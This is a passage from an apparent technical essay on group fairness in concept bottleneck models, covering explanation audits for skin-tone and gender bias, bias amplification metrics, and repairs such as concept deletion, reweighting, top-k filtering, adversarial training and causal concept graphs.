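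Those labels can hide the failure completely. Suppose a labeller sees 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients, all with erythema, and marks it in 90 of the first group and 40 of the second. A model that reproduces every label reports erythema for all the patients labelled "present" and none of those labelled "absent", in both groups. An auditor who uses the labels as $R$ will therefore find no errors in either group, even though the explanations include erythema for 90% of the light-skinned patients and only 40% of the dark-skinned ones.

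Holding the diagnosis fixed, as Li and colleagues did in their audit of SkinCon, is a compromise. People with the same disease can still show different signs, so failing this version of the test suggests an error but does not prove one.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) introduces a metric that, as Popoola and Sheppard describe it, pairs similar people from different groups and compares their feature attributions. The result depends on how the auditor measures similarity. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard compare people who have the same recorded answer. This method would fail with the doctors who graded women half a grade lower than men with the same findings, because it would match women to men with healthier knees.

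Such choices are necessary with any dataset, because each person appears in it with only one group membership. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that observation alone can't establish what explanation someone would have received as a member of another group. Even an inspector with full access to the model has to make assumptions about which differences between people are caused by group membership.

### Two patients with the same disease

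An invented skin model makes the difficulty concrete. It scores the severity of inflammation from two concepts:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{redness} + 1 \times \text{plaque} - 1.5.$$

The clinic refers anyone who scores at least 0.5 to a specialist. Two patients have the same disease at the same severity, but one has light skin and the other has dark skin.

| Patient | Redness | Plaque | From redness | From plaque | Score |
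|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Dark skin | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Only the light-skinned patient gets the referral. Both explanations are exact, so there is no fidelity gap, and the dark-skinned patient can see that she was not referred because the model detected too little redness. An auditor who uses the model's concept values as $R$ would never compare these two patients, because their redness values put them in different cells, but an auditor who uses the true condition would put them in the same cell. One pair can't establish a difference between the groups, but if these patients are typical of their groups, the model fails the second audit.

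Now give the model a third concept, "darkening", with a weight of 2. The light-skinned patient scores 0 on it and the dark-skinned patient 0.5, which adds 1.0 to her score:

$$2 \times 0.3 + 0.9 + 2 \times 0.5 - 1.5 = 1.0.$$

Both patients get the referral, so an audit of outcomes finds nothing wrong. Only their reasons differ.

The difference still matters because correcting a concept can make the scores unequal. Suppose a dermatologist recognises that the "darkening" is the patient's normal skin colour and correctly sets it to 0. The score drops to 0.0 and the patient wrongly loses her referral, because the model still misses the redness and the false darkening no longer offsets that error.

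The darkening might also be real. If treatment clears the redness and the plaque in both patients but leaves her dark marks, his score becomes −1.5 and hers −0.5, so she would look sicker than he does although both have recovered.

A measure from Popoola and Sheppard's work on group counterfactual explanations separates the two kinds of gap. Let $d_j$ be the difference between the groups' average values for concept $j$, among people with the same recorded answer. For a linear model,

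$$\text{outcome gap} = \sum_j w_j d_j, \qquad \text{reason gap} = \sum_j (w_j d_j)^2.$$

Differences in opposite directions cancel in the outcome gap but not in the reason gap. If the two patients represent their groups' averages, both gaps are 1.0 in the original model. Adding "darkening" reduces the outcome gap to zero and raises the reason gap to 2.0. Popoola and Sheppard use the reason gap as a penalty in training, and report that it made explanations more alike on four benchmark datasets while keeping accuracy competitive. They used tabular data rather than images, so applying the measure to concept values extends it beyond what they tested. The reason gap also can't show which group's reasons are wrong.

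### What to measure in each group

A single score can't distinguish a missing concept from a misread one or from leakage, so an audit needs several measurements for each group. In the table, $C$ stands for the true concept values and $\hat{C}$ for the predicted ones.

| Measure | In symbols | Evidence so far for groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $I(Y;X \mid C, A=a)$, ideally near 0 | Indirect, by skin tone |
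| Concept accuracy | $P(\hat{C}_j = C_j \mid A=a)$, with $C_j$ from an independent reference | Inconclusive, by skin tone |
| Leakage | $I(\hat{C};A \mid C)$, ideally near 0 | For gender, in the final answers |
| Gain from interventions | Change in performance for group $a$ | None known |

The gap in knee pain suggests that a concept set can be less complete for one group than for another, but the study that found it did not use a CBM. The closest evidence from a CBM comes from Daneshjou and colleagues. They turned DeepDerm, a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, into a post-hoc CBM with 22 of SkinCon's concepts. They then used AUC to compare how well the two models ranked the lesions in the DDI collection.

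| Skin types | Images | DeepDerm | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (lightest) | 208 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| III–IV | 241 | 0.632 | 0.727 |
| V–VI (darkest) | 207 | 0.528 | 0.542 |

The CBM did slightly better than the original network for patients with the darkest skin, so there is no sign here that the bottleneck harmed them. But at 0.542 it was still barely better than guessing, which means these patients would get faithful explanations of nearly worthless predictions.

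The low score on dark skin could come from missing concepts, wrong concept values or weights that suit other patients better, so these figures don't measure completeness directly. DeepDerm also did poorly, so its score doesn't show how much information the images contain. To isolate completeness, researchers would have to train one predictor on true concept values and a strong one on the images, then compare the two within each group.

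In the CBM, the concepts "Black" and "Purple" both raised the malignancy score, with weights of 0.746 and 0.489. Black is a plausible sign of melanoma. However, inflammation on dark skin often looks purple, so a harmless rash could raise the score on dark skin but not on light skin. Daneshjou and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Measuring concept accuracy by group requires a reference that doesn't share the labels' errors. Li and colleagues warn that accuracy measured against SkinCon's own labels could overstate performance on dark skin, and their check against captions was inconclusive. In-person examinations would be better evidence for erythema. Bogani and colleagues built a small reference of this kind for birds by choosing 20 photographs that clearly showed all six of their concepts and verifying the labels by hand.

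An audit of people would have to be larger. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an auditor needs about 200 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%. To compare how often erythema is missed, the auditor would need about 200 patients in each group who have it. DDI's darkest skin-tone group is barely that large in total, so it could reveal a large disparity in a common sign but not a moderate one in a rare sign.

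*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* measures gender leakage in models that predict activities from photographs. Its metric, *bias amplification*, is how much more a model's predictions reveal a protected attribute than those of an equally accurate model with random errors. The researchers first test how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activity. They then add random errors to the true activities until these are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and repeat the test on them. Bias amplification is the first result minus the second.

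It was 8.19 percentage points for a label-free CBM and 8.68 for a network without concepts. Using CLIP without further training gave 7.12, but at a much lower accuracy (31%, compared with 42% for the CBM). Passing the image through named concepts removed very little of the gender information. Because this metric uses only the final answers, it would not detect the patients who get equal scores for different reasons. An auditor could also test the explanations by training a classifier to guess gender from the predicted concept values and checking how much gender information they add to the true values.

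*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) uses a different kind of test. In its X-rays and skin images, each diagnosis is correlated with one other factor, such as sex, age, race or skin colour. A model that relies on this factor should do badly on images without that correlation. Comparing concept values on the two kinds of images would show which concepts encode the factor.

Interventions could also help one group more than another. *Measuring What Matters* defines their benefit as the improvement in expected performance. Restricted to group $a$, this is

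$$G_a = \mathbb{E}\big[M(f(t(\hat{c},x)),y) - M(f(\hat{c}),y) \mid A=a\big],$$

where $t$ replaces the chosen concept values and $M$ scores the answer. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) reports such gains separately for land birds and water birds on different backgrounds. Keeping only the concepts that describe birds greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served photographs, such as land birds on water, and slightly reduced it for others. A single average would have hidden this.

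For people, the gain from correcting a concept also depends on who corrects it. In the skin example, raising redness from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 1.0 to the score. If clinicians notice such an error in 60% of light-skinned patients and 20% of dark-skinned ones, the average gain is 0.6 for light-skinned patients and 0.2 for dark-skinned ones. A simulated expert that copied a wrong label, as with the brown female birds, could do harm by setting the dark-skinned patient's redness to 0, which would lower her score to −0.6.

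In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnose ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a CBM trained on SkinCon. Seven of them changed concept values, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's answer. The changes generally brought the concepts closer to the recorded labels but did not noticeably improve the diagnoses. Clinicians who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%.

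When clinicians left the model's concepts unchanged, they agreed with its answer on 82% of the photographs. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original answer on 66%, which is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help people trust a model to the right degree, but clinicians may equally have made changes when they already disagreed. Ten photographs are too few to show whether clinicians corrected concepts as well on dark skin as on light skin.

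### Understanding and contesting the reasons

These measurements concern the model and the clinician, but an explanation is also supposed to help the patient. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. It assumes these people are laypeople and distinguishes contestability from recourse, which concerns getting a better decision in future. The information need not be an explanation, since knowing that the model was uncertain about a case can also help someone challenge the decision.

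A CBM gives the patient without a referral something specific to dispute. She can point out that her skin is hot and inflamed, a doctor can change the redness value, and both can see that the answer changes. With a post-hoc explanation, the clinic could reply that the explanation was wrong and that the model had not used redness in that way.

However, a successful correction doesn't prove that the new answer is right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of challenge. The strongest shows that the decision was wrong about the person's true outcome, and the next strongest shows that it was wrong about what the person's features justified. The paper argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the two weaker levels, and that other evidence, such as equally good models that disagree about the case,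 can support stronger challenges. A CBM improves on this somewhat, because a doctor can check its concept values against the patient. But examining her skin won't reveal whether the weight of 2 on redness is wrong.

The patient also has to understand the concept. In Daneshjou and colleagues' CBM, one of the largest weights was for "telangiectasia", the medical term for small, visibly widened blood vessels. Few patients could say whether they have it. Even a plain word can mislead, since a patient whose inflammation looks purple might agree that her skin isn't red and accept a wrong value.

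Long explanations are harder still to contest. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a photograph of someone frying food, for which the model used 332 contributions. The largest were sensible, such as a stove and a kitchen. But when the researchers kept only the top 25, the model's answer changed from "frying" to "cooking". The other 307 were individually small and hard to interpret, but together they determined the answer, so someone could successfully dispute every readable reason without addressing them.

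When a model lacks a relevant concept, its explanation gives the patient nothing to dispute. The Black patient whose knee hurts more than its grade suggests may find that every concept value in the explanation is correct. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) calls a related wrong *hermeneutical injustice*. People suffer it when society lacks the concepts they need to make sense of their experience, because people like them have had too little part in shaping society's concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which women endured before it had a name.

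The comparison only partly fits the knee example. Fricker does not count every gap in understanding as an injustice, and a patient whose disease nobody has yet identified may simply be unlucky. The gap looks more like an injustice if doctors built their standards around some patients and failed to ask whether those standards suited others. Dark skin is a clearer case because dermatologists already have the word "violaceous", and a model lacks this knowledge only because of how people chose and labelled its concepts.

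Fricker also describes *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credibility. An exact explanation could make this worse, because a doctor who doubts a patient's account of her pain can point to correct findings that add up to a mild grade.

Popoola and Sheppard use the narrower term *epistemic fairness* for what happens once people have an explanation. Identical explanations can still be epistemically unfair, for instance because some people have less medical knowledge. They also cite research in which users from marginalised groups were less likely to challenge algorithmic explanations because of differences in power. No existing metric measures epistemic accessibility, so they recommend studies that test whether members of the affected groups can identify the main reason for a decision, know how to contest it, and consider it fair.

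The existing user studies of CBMs put participants in the role of the person who decides. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them correctly classified 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Seeing the concepts helped people reject wrong answers in this experiment, but the bird experiment showed no significant difference. In both experiments, compared with participants who saw only the answer, those who had changed concepts were less convinced that the system could outperform a novice. Their doubt may be reasonable, since one in five of the system's answers was wrong.

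Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a CBM. Showing players the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Letting players change them brought no significant further gain. Bogani and colleagues object that there were only 13 players in each condition and that blackjack is unlike the tasks for which people build CBMs. Neither team asked people to contest a decision about themselves.

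### When explanations should differ

Some differences between groups are real, and an accurate explanation should reflect them. Suppose 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have a bone spur, and the model detects every spur and gives it a weight of 1.2. The average contribution is 0.72 for older patients and 0.24 for younger ones. Under distributional parity, this gap of 0.48 would count as unfair, even though the model is right about every patient. The developer could remove the gap only by making the model report spurs wrongly or give them less weight.

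This is a good objection to distributional parity, and it shows that CBMs don't satisfy that axiom by design. It doesn't affect the conditional test, which compares older patients who have a spur with younger patients who have one.

The objection is harder to answer when the same disease looks different in different people. If the extra pigment changes recorded on dark skin are real, an auditor who compares patients with the same disease would require the same explanations for patients who show different signs. Comparing patients with the same actual signs avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the developer defines each sign.

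The dark-skinned patient's redness value of 0.3 may be correct if the concept means that the skin looks red, but it is an error if the concept means increased blood flow, as in the British dermatologists' definition of erythema. Under the first definition, the model's explanation is true, but the model still underestimates her inflammation because it treats redness as an equally good guide to inflammation in everyone. The fault then lies in the concept set, which needs a sign of inflammation that is reliable on her skin.

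Different reasons can therefore be fair if they are true and lead to equally accurate answers. "Darkening" could be such a reason if it tracked inflammation on dark skin as closely as redness does on light skin. Marks that remain after the inflammation has healed don't track it that closely.

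## What removing or correcting concepts achieves

If a concept such as "darkening" or "necktie" mainly carries information about a person's race or gender, the obvious fix is to remove it. A developer can do this quickly in a concept bottleneck model because each concept has a name and its own weights. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Schrasing Tong and colleagues at MIT tested whether removing such concepts makes the model fairer and compared this approach with two other fixes.

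### The activity model and its gender labels

Tong and colleagues used the label-free CBM described earlier, which recognises 200 activities from concepts that GPT-3 wrote. Its 20,792 photographs come from imSitu, a collection where annotators recorded the activity in each picture and who is doing it. Training penalises large weights, so many end up at exactly zero.

The gender labels come from the words annotators used for the person in each picture. For example, a picture counts as male if the word was "man", "father" or "groom", and as female if it was "woman", "aunt" or "bride". This gave 10,794 male and 9,998 female pictures. The split was less even within single activities, where on average 61.5% of the people had the same gender. The method allows only two genders and records how an annotator described someone, which may differ from how that person identifies.

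### Computing bias amplification

The fairness measure, bias amplification, comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). It compares how well a classifier, called the attacker, can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activities with how well it can do so from the true activities with random errors added.

Write $\ell_{\text{model}}(a)$ and $\ell_{\text{data}}(a)$ for the two shares of correct guesses, at the same F1 score $a$, a measure of accuracy. Then

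$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{model}}(a) - \ell_{\text{data}}(a).$$

In an invented collection of pictures of 100 women and 100 men, 60 women and 40 men are frying, and 40 women and 60 men are welding. An attacker who guesses "woman" for frying and "man" for welding is right 60% of the time. If a model got 20% of the pictures wrong at random, it would predict frying for 56 women and 44 men, and the attacker would be right 56% of the time. If it instead made the same number of mistakes by labelling 20 of the women who weld as frying and 20 of the men who fry as welding, it would predict frying for 80 women and 20 men. The attacker would then be right 80% of the time, and the amplification would be 24 points, the difference between 80% and 56%.

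Even with zero amplification, this model would not be fair in every sense. Amplification measures only the bias the model adds, so the model would still associate frying with women as strongly as the collection does.

Wang and colleagues also tried to solve the problem by balancing the data. They picked a subset of imSitu with equal numbers of men and women for each activity, so that the labels revealed almost nothing about gender. Amplification was 21.6 points, compared with 20.5 on the full collection. They suspect features that nobody labelled. If children appear in many cooking pictures, and also appear more often with women than with men, a network can learn to predict cooking when it sees a child, and will then predict it too often for women. (Their figures are higher than Tong and colleagues' partly because their attacker saw the model's raw score for every activity instead of only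 its final answer.)

The table gives Tong and colleagues' main results. The network without concepts is a layer trained directly on CLIP's description of the image.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12 |
| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| Same, with adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21 |
| CBM | 41.51% | 8.19 |
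| Same, with adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87 |
| CBM, strongest concepts only | 43.35% | 7.84 |
| Same, with adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29 |

### Deleting the most biased concepts

Tong and colleagues chose concepts to delete in two ways. They asked a language model to rate how strongly each phrase was associated with gender, and took the 46 with the highest ratings. They also trained the CBM to predict gender instead of activities, and took the 50 concepts with the largest weights.

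Deleting concepts and retraining the model did not make it fairer, which surprised the researchers. They then kept the original model and set the unwanted concepts to zero at test time, so the other weights could not adjust. Amplification fell by 0.3 points with the language model's list and 0.5 with the other, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points with both. These effects are small, and the researchers averaged five runs without giving a margin of error.

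The way CLIP works explains why retraining undid the deletion. The version of CLIP in this study describes an image by a vector $v$ of 512 numbers. Each concept value is the match between that vector and the vector for a phrase, so all the concept values together are $c = Tv$, where each row of the matrix $T$ belongs to one phrase. The label predictor computes activity scores $Wc$. Deleting some concepts removes rows from $T$ and leaves a smaller matrix $T'$. As long as the remaining phrases still point in 512 independent directions, the weights

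$$W' = W\,T\,(T')^{+}$$

give exactly the same scores as before for every image, because $(T')^{+}T'$ is the identity matrix. The model had concepts to spare: some versions gave weight to an average of 804 concepts per activity. Retraining could therefore recover whatever the deleted concepts had contributed, with only the penalty on large weights to discourage it. The same algebra explains why the CBM was nearly as biased as the network without concepts, since both can compute much the same functions of CLIP's vector.

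Deleting a concept and retraining the model may even do harm. The word "necktie" disappears from every explanation, but the model still uses the information under the names of other concepts. Someone checking the explanations for gender bias would find fewer signs of it, even though the predictions were as biased as before.

### Reweighting the training images

Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that shorter concept lists behave differently. One of their models was a post-hoc CBM with roughly 10 to 30 concepts, far too few to reconstruct CLIP's vector. The main test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Six users marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach", and a language model did the same in a separate run.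 The table shows accuracy for the group the model classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

| Treatment of the marked concepts | Birds, users' choices | Birds, language model's choices | Celebrity faces, language model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.8% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Deletion | 13.9% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 38.0% | 22.2% |
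| Deletion and retraining on reweighted images | 55.6% | 61.9% | 53.3% |

Deletion alone made the results worse here, probably because the model relied on the background and gave little weight to the birds. Ordinary retraining helped, but the model began using the background again. After users removed concepts such as "forest" and "tree", the retrained model identified landbirds partly by "bamboo". On a second collection of images, retraining did not help.

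Reweighting uses the marked concepts before discarding them. Let $v$ now stand for their values in an image and $y$ for the correct answer. Enouen and Galhotra make a copy of the data in which they shuffle the answers at random, which breaks any link between $v$ and $y$. They train a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, and give each image the weight

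$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \approx \frac{p(v)\,p(y)}{p(v,y)}.$$

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and 45% of the pictures show a waterbird on water. Each of those pictures gets a weight of $0.25/0.45 \approx 0.56$, while each of the 5% that show a waterbird on land gets a weight of $0.25/0.05 = 5$. In the weighted data, the background no longer predicts the bird, so a substitute for "beach" would not help the retrained model.

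This addresses the weakness that Tong and colleagues ran into, and it needs only the values of the concepts that people object to, not a record of anyone's gender or race. A developer could mark "necktie" and reweight the activity pictures, though neither team tried this. The results also vary a good deal, with the 55.6% for birds having a standard deviation of 15 points across the six users' sessions. If CLIP recognises a marked concept less reliably in one group, the weights will also be less reliable for that group.

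### "Nurse" and "necktie"

Somebody still has to decide which concepts are objectionable. In the activity model, the concepts that most strongly indicated a man included "a necktie", "a tie rack", "a surgeon", "a football" and "clay". Those that most strongly indicated a woman included "a blouse", "a nurse", "a midwife", "a receptionist desk" and "a goal".

Tong and colleagues would remove "necktie" and "blouse", which reveal gender through clothing. They are less sure about "nurse" and "football", because these can help to recognise an activity. The cases differ in how much concept $j$ reveals about gender among people doing the same activity, $I(\hat{C}_j;A \mid Y)$, and how much it reveals about the activity among people of the same gender, $I(\hat{C}_j;Y \mid A)$. "Necktie" presumably reveals a lot about gender and little about most activities, so removing it should barely affect activity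 recognition. "Nurse" may reveal a lot about both. Nobody has published these values for the 1,976 phrases.

The value of "nurse" may also reflect a gender stereotype as much as a job. If CLIP matches the word better with a woman in scrubs than with a man in the same clothes, male nurses get a wrong value. A developer could replace "nurse" with visible things, such as a syringe or a medical uniform. Tong and colleagues recommend a similar change for abstract concepts, such as using "arms embraced" instead of "love", but did not test such replacements.

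The objection may also apply to only some of a model's answers. For example, a necktie is good evidence that somebody is tying a tie but poor evidence that somebody is giving a speech. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that their method can't make this distinction, because users can only keep or remove a concept for the whole task.

"Clay" and "goal" have no obvious connection with gender. They may rank near the top of the lists because of who happened to be photographed with such things, or because their values contain extra information that the names don't describe. Someone who judged the concepts by name alone would leave them in.

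### Keeping only the strongest concepts

Tong and colleagues had more success with a filter that keeps the $k$ highest concept values for each image and sets the rest to zero. This removes many of the small contributions that together carry hidden information. With $k = 30$, the model was 37.5% accurate, compared with about 12% for a model that reached a similar number of contributions by forcing more weights to zero.

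In the version reported in the table, the filtered model was 1.8 points more accurate than the ordinary CBM and had 0.35 points less amplification. Its explanations did not necessarily become readable, however. The filtered model came close to the accuracy of the network without concepts at $k = 1{,}000$, which is too many concepts for a person to check. Rounding the remaining values into coarse steps reduced bias a little further when $k$ was large.

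The filter needs no gender labels, so a developer could use it on data without them, or for race and age, which imSitu doesn't record. Tong and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness", the usual term for leaving the protected attribute out of a decision. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains that fairness through unawareness prevents overt discrimination but can lead to covert discrimination if the data are biased. The 7.84 points of amplification that remained after filtering are consistent with this.

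The filter could also disadvantage some groups, because it relies on the assumption that the most important concepts have the highest values. CLIP tends to score household objects lower in photographs from poorer homes, so the filter might keep a stove in the explanation for a rich home but drop it for a poor one. Tong and colleagues measured only gender, so they did not test this.

### Training against an adversary

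*Adversarial training* gave the largest reductions. While the model learns to predict activities, a second network, the adversary $h$, learns to guess the person's gender from the model's output. The model's loss falls when it gets the activity right and when the adversary gets the gender wrong:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big) - \gamma\, L_A\big(h(f(\hat{c}^{(i)})), a^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

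where $a^{(i)}$ is the recorded gender and $\gamma$ sets how much hiding it matters. Deletion targets particular concepts, and other concepts can replace them. This loss penalises any combination of concepts that gives the gender away in the answer.

Wang and colleagues had already applied this approach to an ordinary network, where it cut amplification on imSitu from 20.5 to 6.6 points while the F1 score fell only from 40.1 to 37.9. Blacking out the people in the pictures reduced amplification less, to 10.1 points, and lowered the F1 score much more, to 22.8.

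In the CBM study, adversarial training lowered amplification by 1.3 to 1.6 points for all three models. Tong and colleagues report a total improvement of 28% for their best model, from 8.68 to 6.29. However, 8.68 is the score of the network without concepts before any correction. The same adversarial training lowered that network's score to 7.21, so the concepts and the filter account for a further reduction of only 13%, from 7.21 to 6.29.

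Tong and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training achieves a better trade-off than deletion. This clearly holds for the filtered model, where adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.66 points and amplification by 1.55. It is less clear for the ordinary CBM, where accuracy fell by 1.45 points and amplification by 1.32. Setting the 50 most gendered concepts to zero gave nearly the same ratio, lowering accuracy by about 0.6 points and amplification by 0.5, though adversarial training can reduce amplification further.

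The training goal is also very close to the test, since both depend on how well a network can guess gender from the model's answer. A good result on that test does not show whether the model became fairer in other ways, such as making as many mistakes about men as about women.

The adversary does not receive the explanations, so it can't penalise differences in reasons that cancel out in the answer, as they did in the invented skin model. Tong and colleagues examined how concepts' average contributions to predictions of frying changed. The contributions that rose most were from concepts clearly related to frying, and those that fell included "a kitchen timer", which could equally suggest cooking. However, some of the largest changes in weight involved concepts unrelated to frying. The researchers did not compare explanations for men with those for women, so they did not measure how any of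 their repairs affected the fairness of explanations.

### Blocking a path between concepts

Some concepts influence others, and deleting a concept can leave that influence in place. For example, an employer might consider attractive people better qualified, and then hire people for being qualified. Deleting "Attractive" from a hiring model would not remove its effect on "Qualified".

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The model, called C²BM, computes each concept from its direct causes:

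$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{causes of } i} \theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j.$$

The final answer is the last concept in the graph. A neural network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ separately for each image $x$. When somebody intervenes on a concept, every concept that follows from it changes, and the concepts that lead to it no longer have any influence through it.

To test this on a fairness problem, De Felice and colleagues imagined a hiring manager who favours attractive applicants for a film role that requires a pointed nose. They added two labels to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. "Qualified" was true if CelebA recorded the person as attractive, or as wearing both heavy makeup and lipstick. "Should be hired" was true if the person was "Qualified" and had a pointed nose. "Attractive" affected "Should be hired" only through "Qualified".

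They measured how much the answer changes when they switch "Attractive" on and off inside the model:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Y} \mid do(\text{Attractive}=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Y} \mid do(\text{Attractive}=0)\big],$$

where $do$ means setting the value by hand. Then they fixed "Qualified" and measured the effect again.

| Model | Effect of "Attractive" before | Effect after fixing "Qualified" |
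|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear label predictor | 12.3% | 21.9% |
| CBM, neural label predictor | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 19.0% | 8.2% |
| C²BM | 25.1% | 0.0% |

In an ordinary CBM, "Attractive" connects directly to the answer, so fixing "Qualified" can't block its effect. Fixing "Qualified" can even strengthen that effect, probably because of the function that turns a score into a probability. Adding 1 to a score of −3 raises the probability from 5% to 12%, but adding 1 to a score of −0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. If fixing "Qualified" moves people's scores towards 0, the same weight on "Attractive" changes the probability more.

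The result for C²BM is zero because, once "Qualified" is fixed, the graph has no path from the concept "Attractive" to the answer. The photograph can still affect the answer because the weights depend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "Qualified" a weight of 0.9 for faces it has learned to associate with attractiveness and 0.6 for other faces. Fixing "Qualified" at 1 for everybody would still give the first group higher scores. The test would not detect this because it switches "Attractive" on and off but leaves the photograph unchanged. De Felice and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

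Fixing "Qualified" for everyone is also a blunt intervention. It does no harm here because the label reflects only looks, but in a real hiring model the label would also reflect training and experience, and fixing it would discard those too. Removing only the arrow from "Attractive" to "Qualified" would be more precise. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes the general approach, which is to divide the influence of a protected attribute into separate paths and have an expert on the situation judge which are fair. The expert has to make these judgements because the graph only provides a way to apply them.

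Blocking an unfair path reliably depends on the graph being right. In the hiring example, De Felice and colleagues knew the path because they had written the rules. Normally their system finds the arrows with a statistical search through the data, then uses a language model to settle the doubtful ones. They tested it on five networks whose true structure is known. With 10,000 examples, it made 1 mistake on the smallest network, which has 8 arrows, and 18 on a model of car insurance risks, which has 52. With 100 examples, it made 47 mistakes on the insurance network. If a mistake is a missing arrow, a developer may block one unfair path without realizing that another remains open.

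Accuracy would not reveal errors in the graph. When De Felice and colleagues deliberately reversed, added or removed arrows, the model predicted almost as well as before. On one network, accuracy was 74.0% with 5% of the arrows altered and 72.4% with all of them altered. They present this as robustness, and for prediction it is. For fairness, it means that a model can predict well even if its graph misrepresents how the bias arises.

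A correct graph doesn't repair the concept predictor either. In one experiment, the colour of a digit indicated whether it was odd or even during training but not during testing. All the models, including C²BM, fell to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. C²BM reached 100% only after the researchers entered the correct digit by hand. Similarly, an accurate graph of skin disease would not help a model that fails to detect erythema on dark skin.

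### Letting affected people choose

All these repairs start from a list that developers or a language model drew up. People affected by the model's predictions might object to different concepts, or notice that one is missing. The case for involving them rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The nine limitations of concept-based models in Sinha and Zhang's survey include leakage and ineffective interventions, but not unequal treatment of groups or who chooses the concepts. They propose future research on privacy and on concept discovery by language models.

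The closest tested example is Enouen and Galhotra's study with six users, whose choices changed what a model relied on. But the users were removing backgrounds from animal pictures, where almost everybody would agree on what is irrelevant. For the worst-served birds, their choices also led to no better results than the language model's (55.6% compared with 61.9%). The study is weak evidence about a concept such as "nurse", where a person's view may depend on having been mistaken for one.

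Participation would be slow, since a person spending ten seconds on each of the activity model's 1,976 concepts would need about five and a half hours to read them all. A majority vote would also repeat the problem with the rarity filter for knees. If a group makes up 16% of the panel, the others can outvote it on every concept that matters only to its members. The panel would need a rule to prevent this, such as keeping any concept that most members of one group consider important.

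A more basic problem is that deleting a concept can fail to remove its influence. If a panel votes to remove "necktie" and retraining restores its influence through other concepts, the vote has changed only the wording of the explanations. Letting a panel choose concepts is useful only if those concepts determine what information the model uses, so developers would have to limit leakage first.

### Adding concepts and keeping rival sets

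Adding a concept avoids that problem, because it gives the model information openly instead of trying to take it away. In the invented skin model, a patient with dark skin scored 0.0 because the model saw little redness, while an equally ill patient with light skin scored 1.0. Suppose the developer adds "violaceous" with a weight of 2, and the dark-skinned patient has a value of 0.5. Her score becomes

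$$2 \times 0.3 + 0.9 + 2 \times 0.5 - 1.5 = 1.0,$$

and she gets the referral. The arithmetic is the same as for "darkening", but the violaceous colour fades when the inflammation does, so both patients score −1.5 after successful treatment.

The difficulty is getting the labels. SkinCon's dermatologist marked "Purple" in only 2.6% of the photographs, so the 5% threshold used for the knee model would exclude it. A developer would have to collect more pictures of inflamed dark skin and have people who know its appearance label them. The knee-pain study gives some reason to expect this to help, since its network accounted for much more of the racial gap when the training data included Black patients. But that network had no concept bottleneck, and its developers added patients rather than concepts.

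A proper test would train the same CBM with and without the new concept, measure each group's errors against a reliable outcome, such as a biopsy or an in-person examination, and compare the two models. It would also have to check the errors for other patients, because a new concept changes the weights for everyone.

Adding another concept won't help when people disagree about what an existing one means, as they sometimes do. Developers usually resolve such disagreements by majority vote or by discarding disputed cases. They could instead keep several sets of labels, train a model on each, and show where the models' answers differ. For example, two people independently labelled CelebA's faces, and two models that each perfectly learned one person's labels would disagree about "Attractive" on more than a third of the photographs. An explanation that included "Attractive: yes" could mention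 this disagreement.

For two complete models, a developer could report the share of people in each group $a$ who would get a different answer:

$$P\big(f_1(g_1(x)) \neq f_2(g_2(x)) \mid A = a\big).$$

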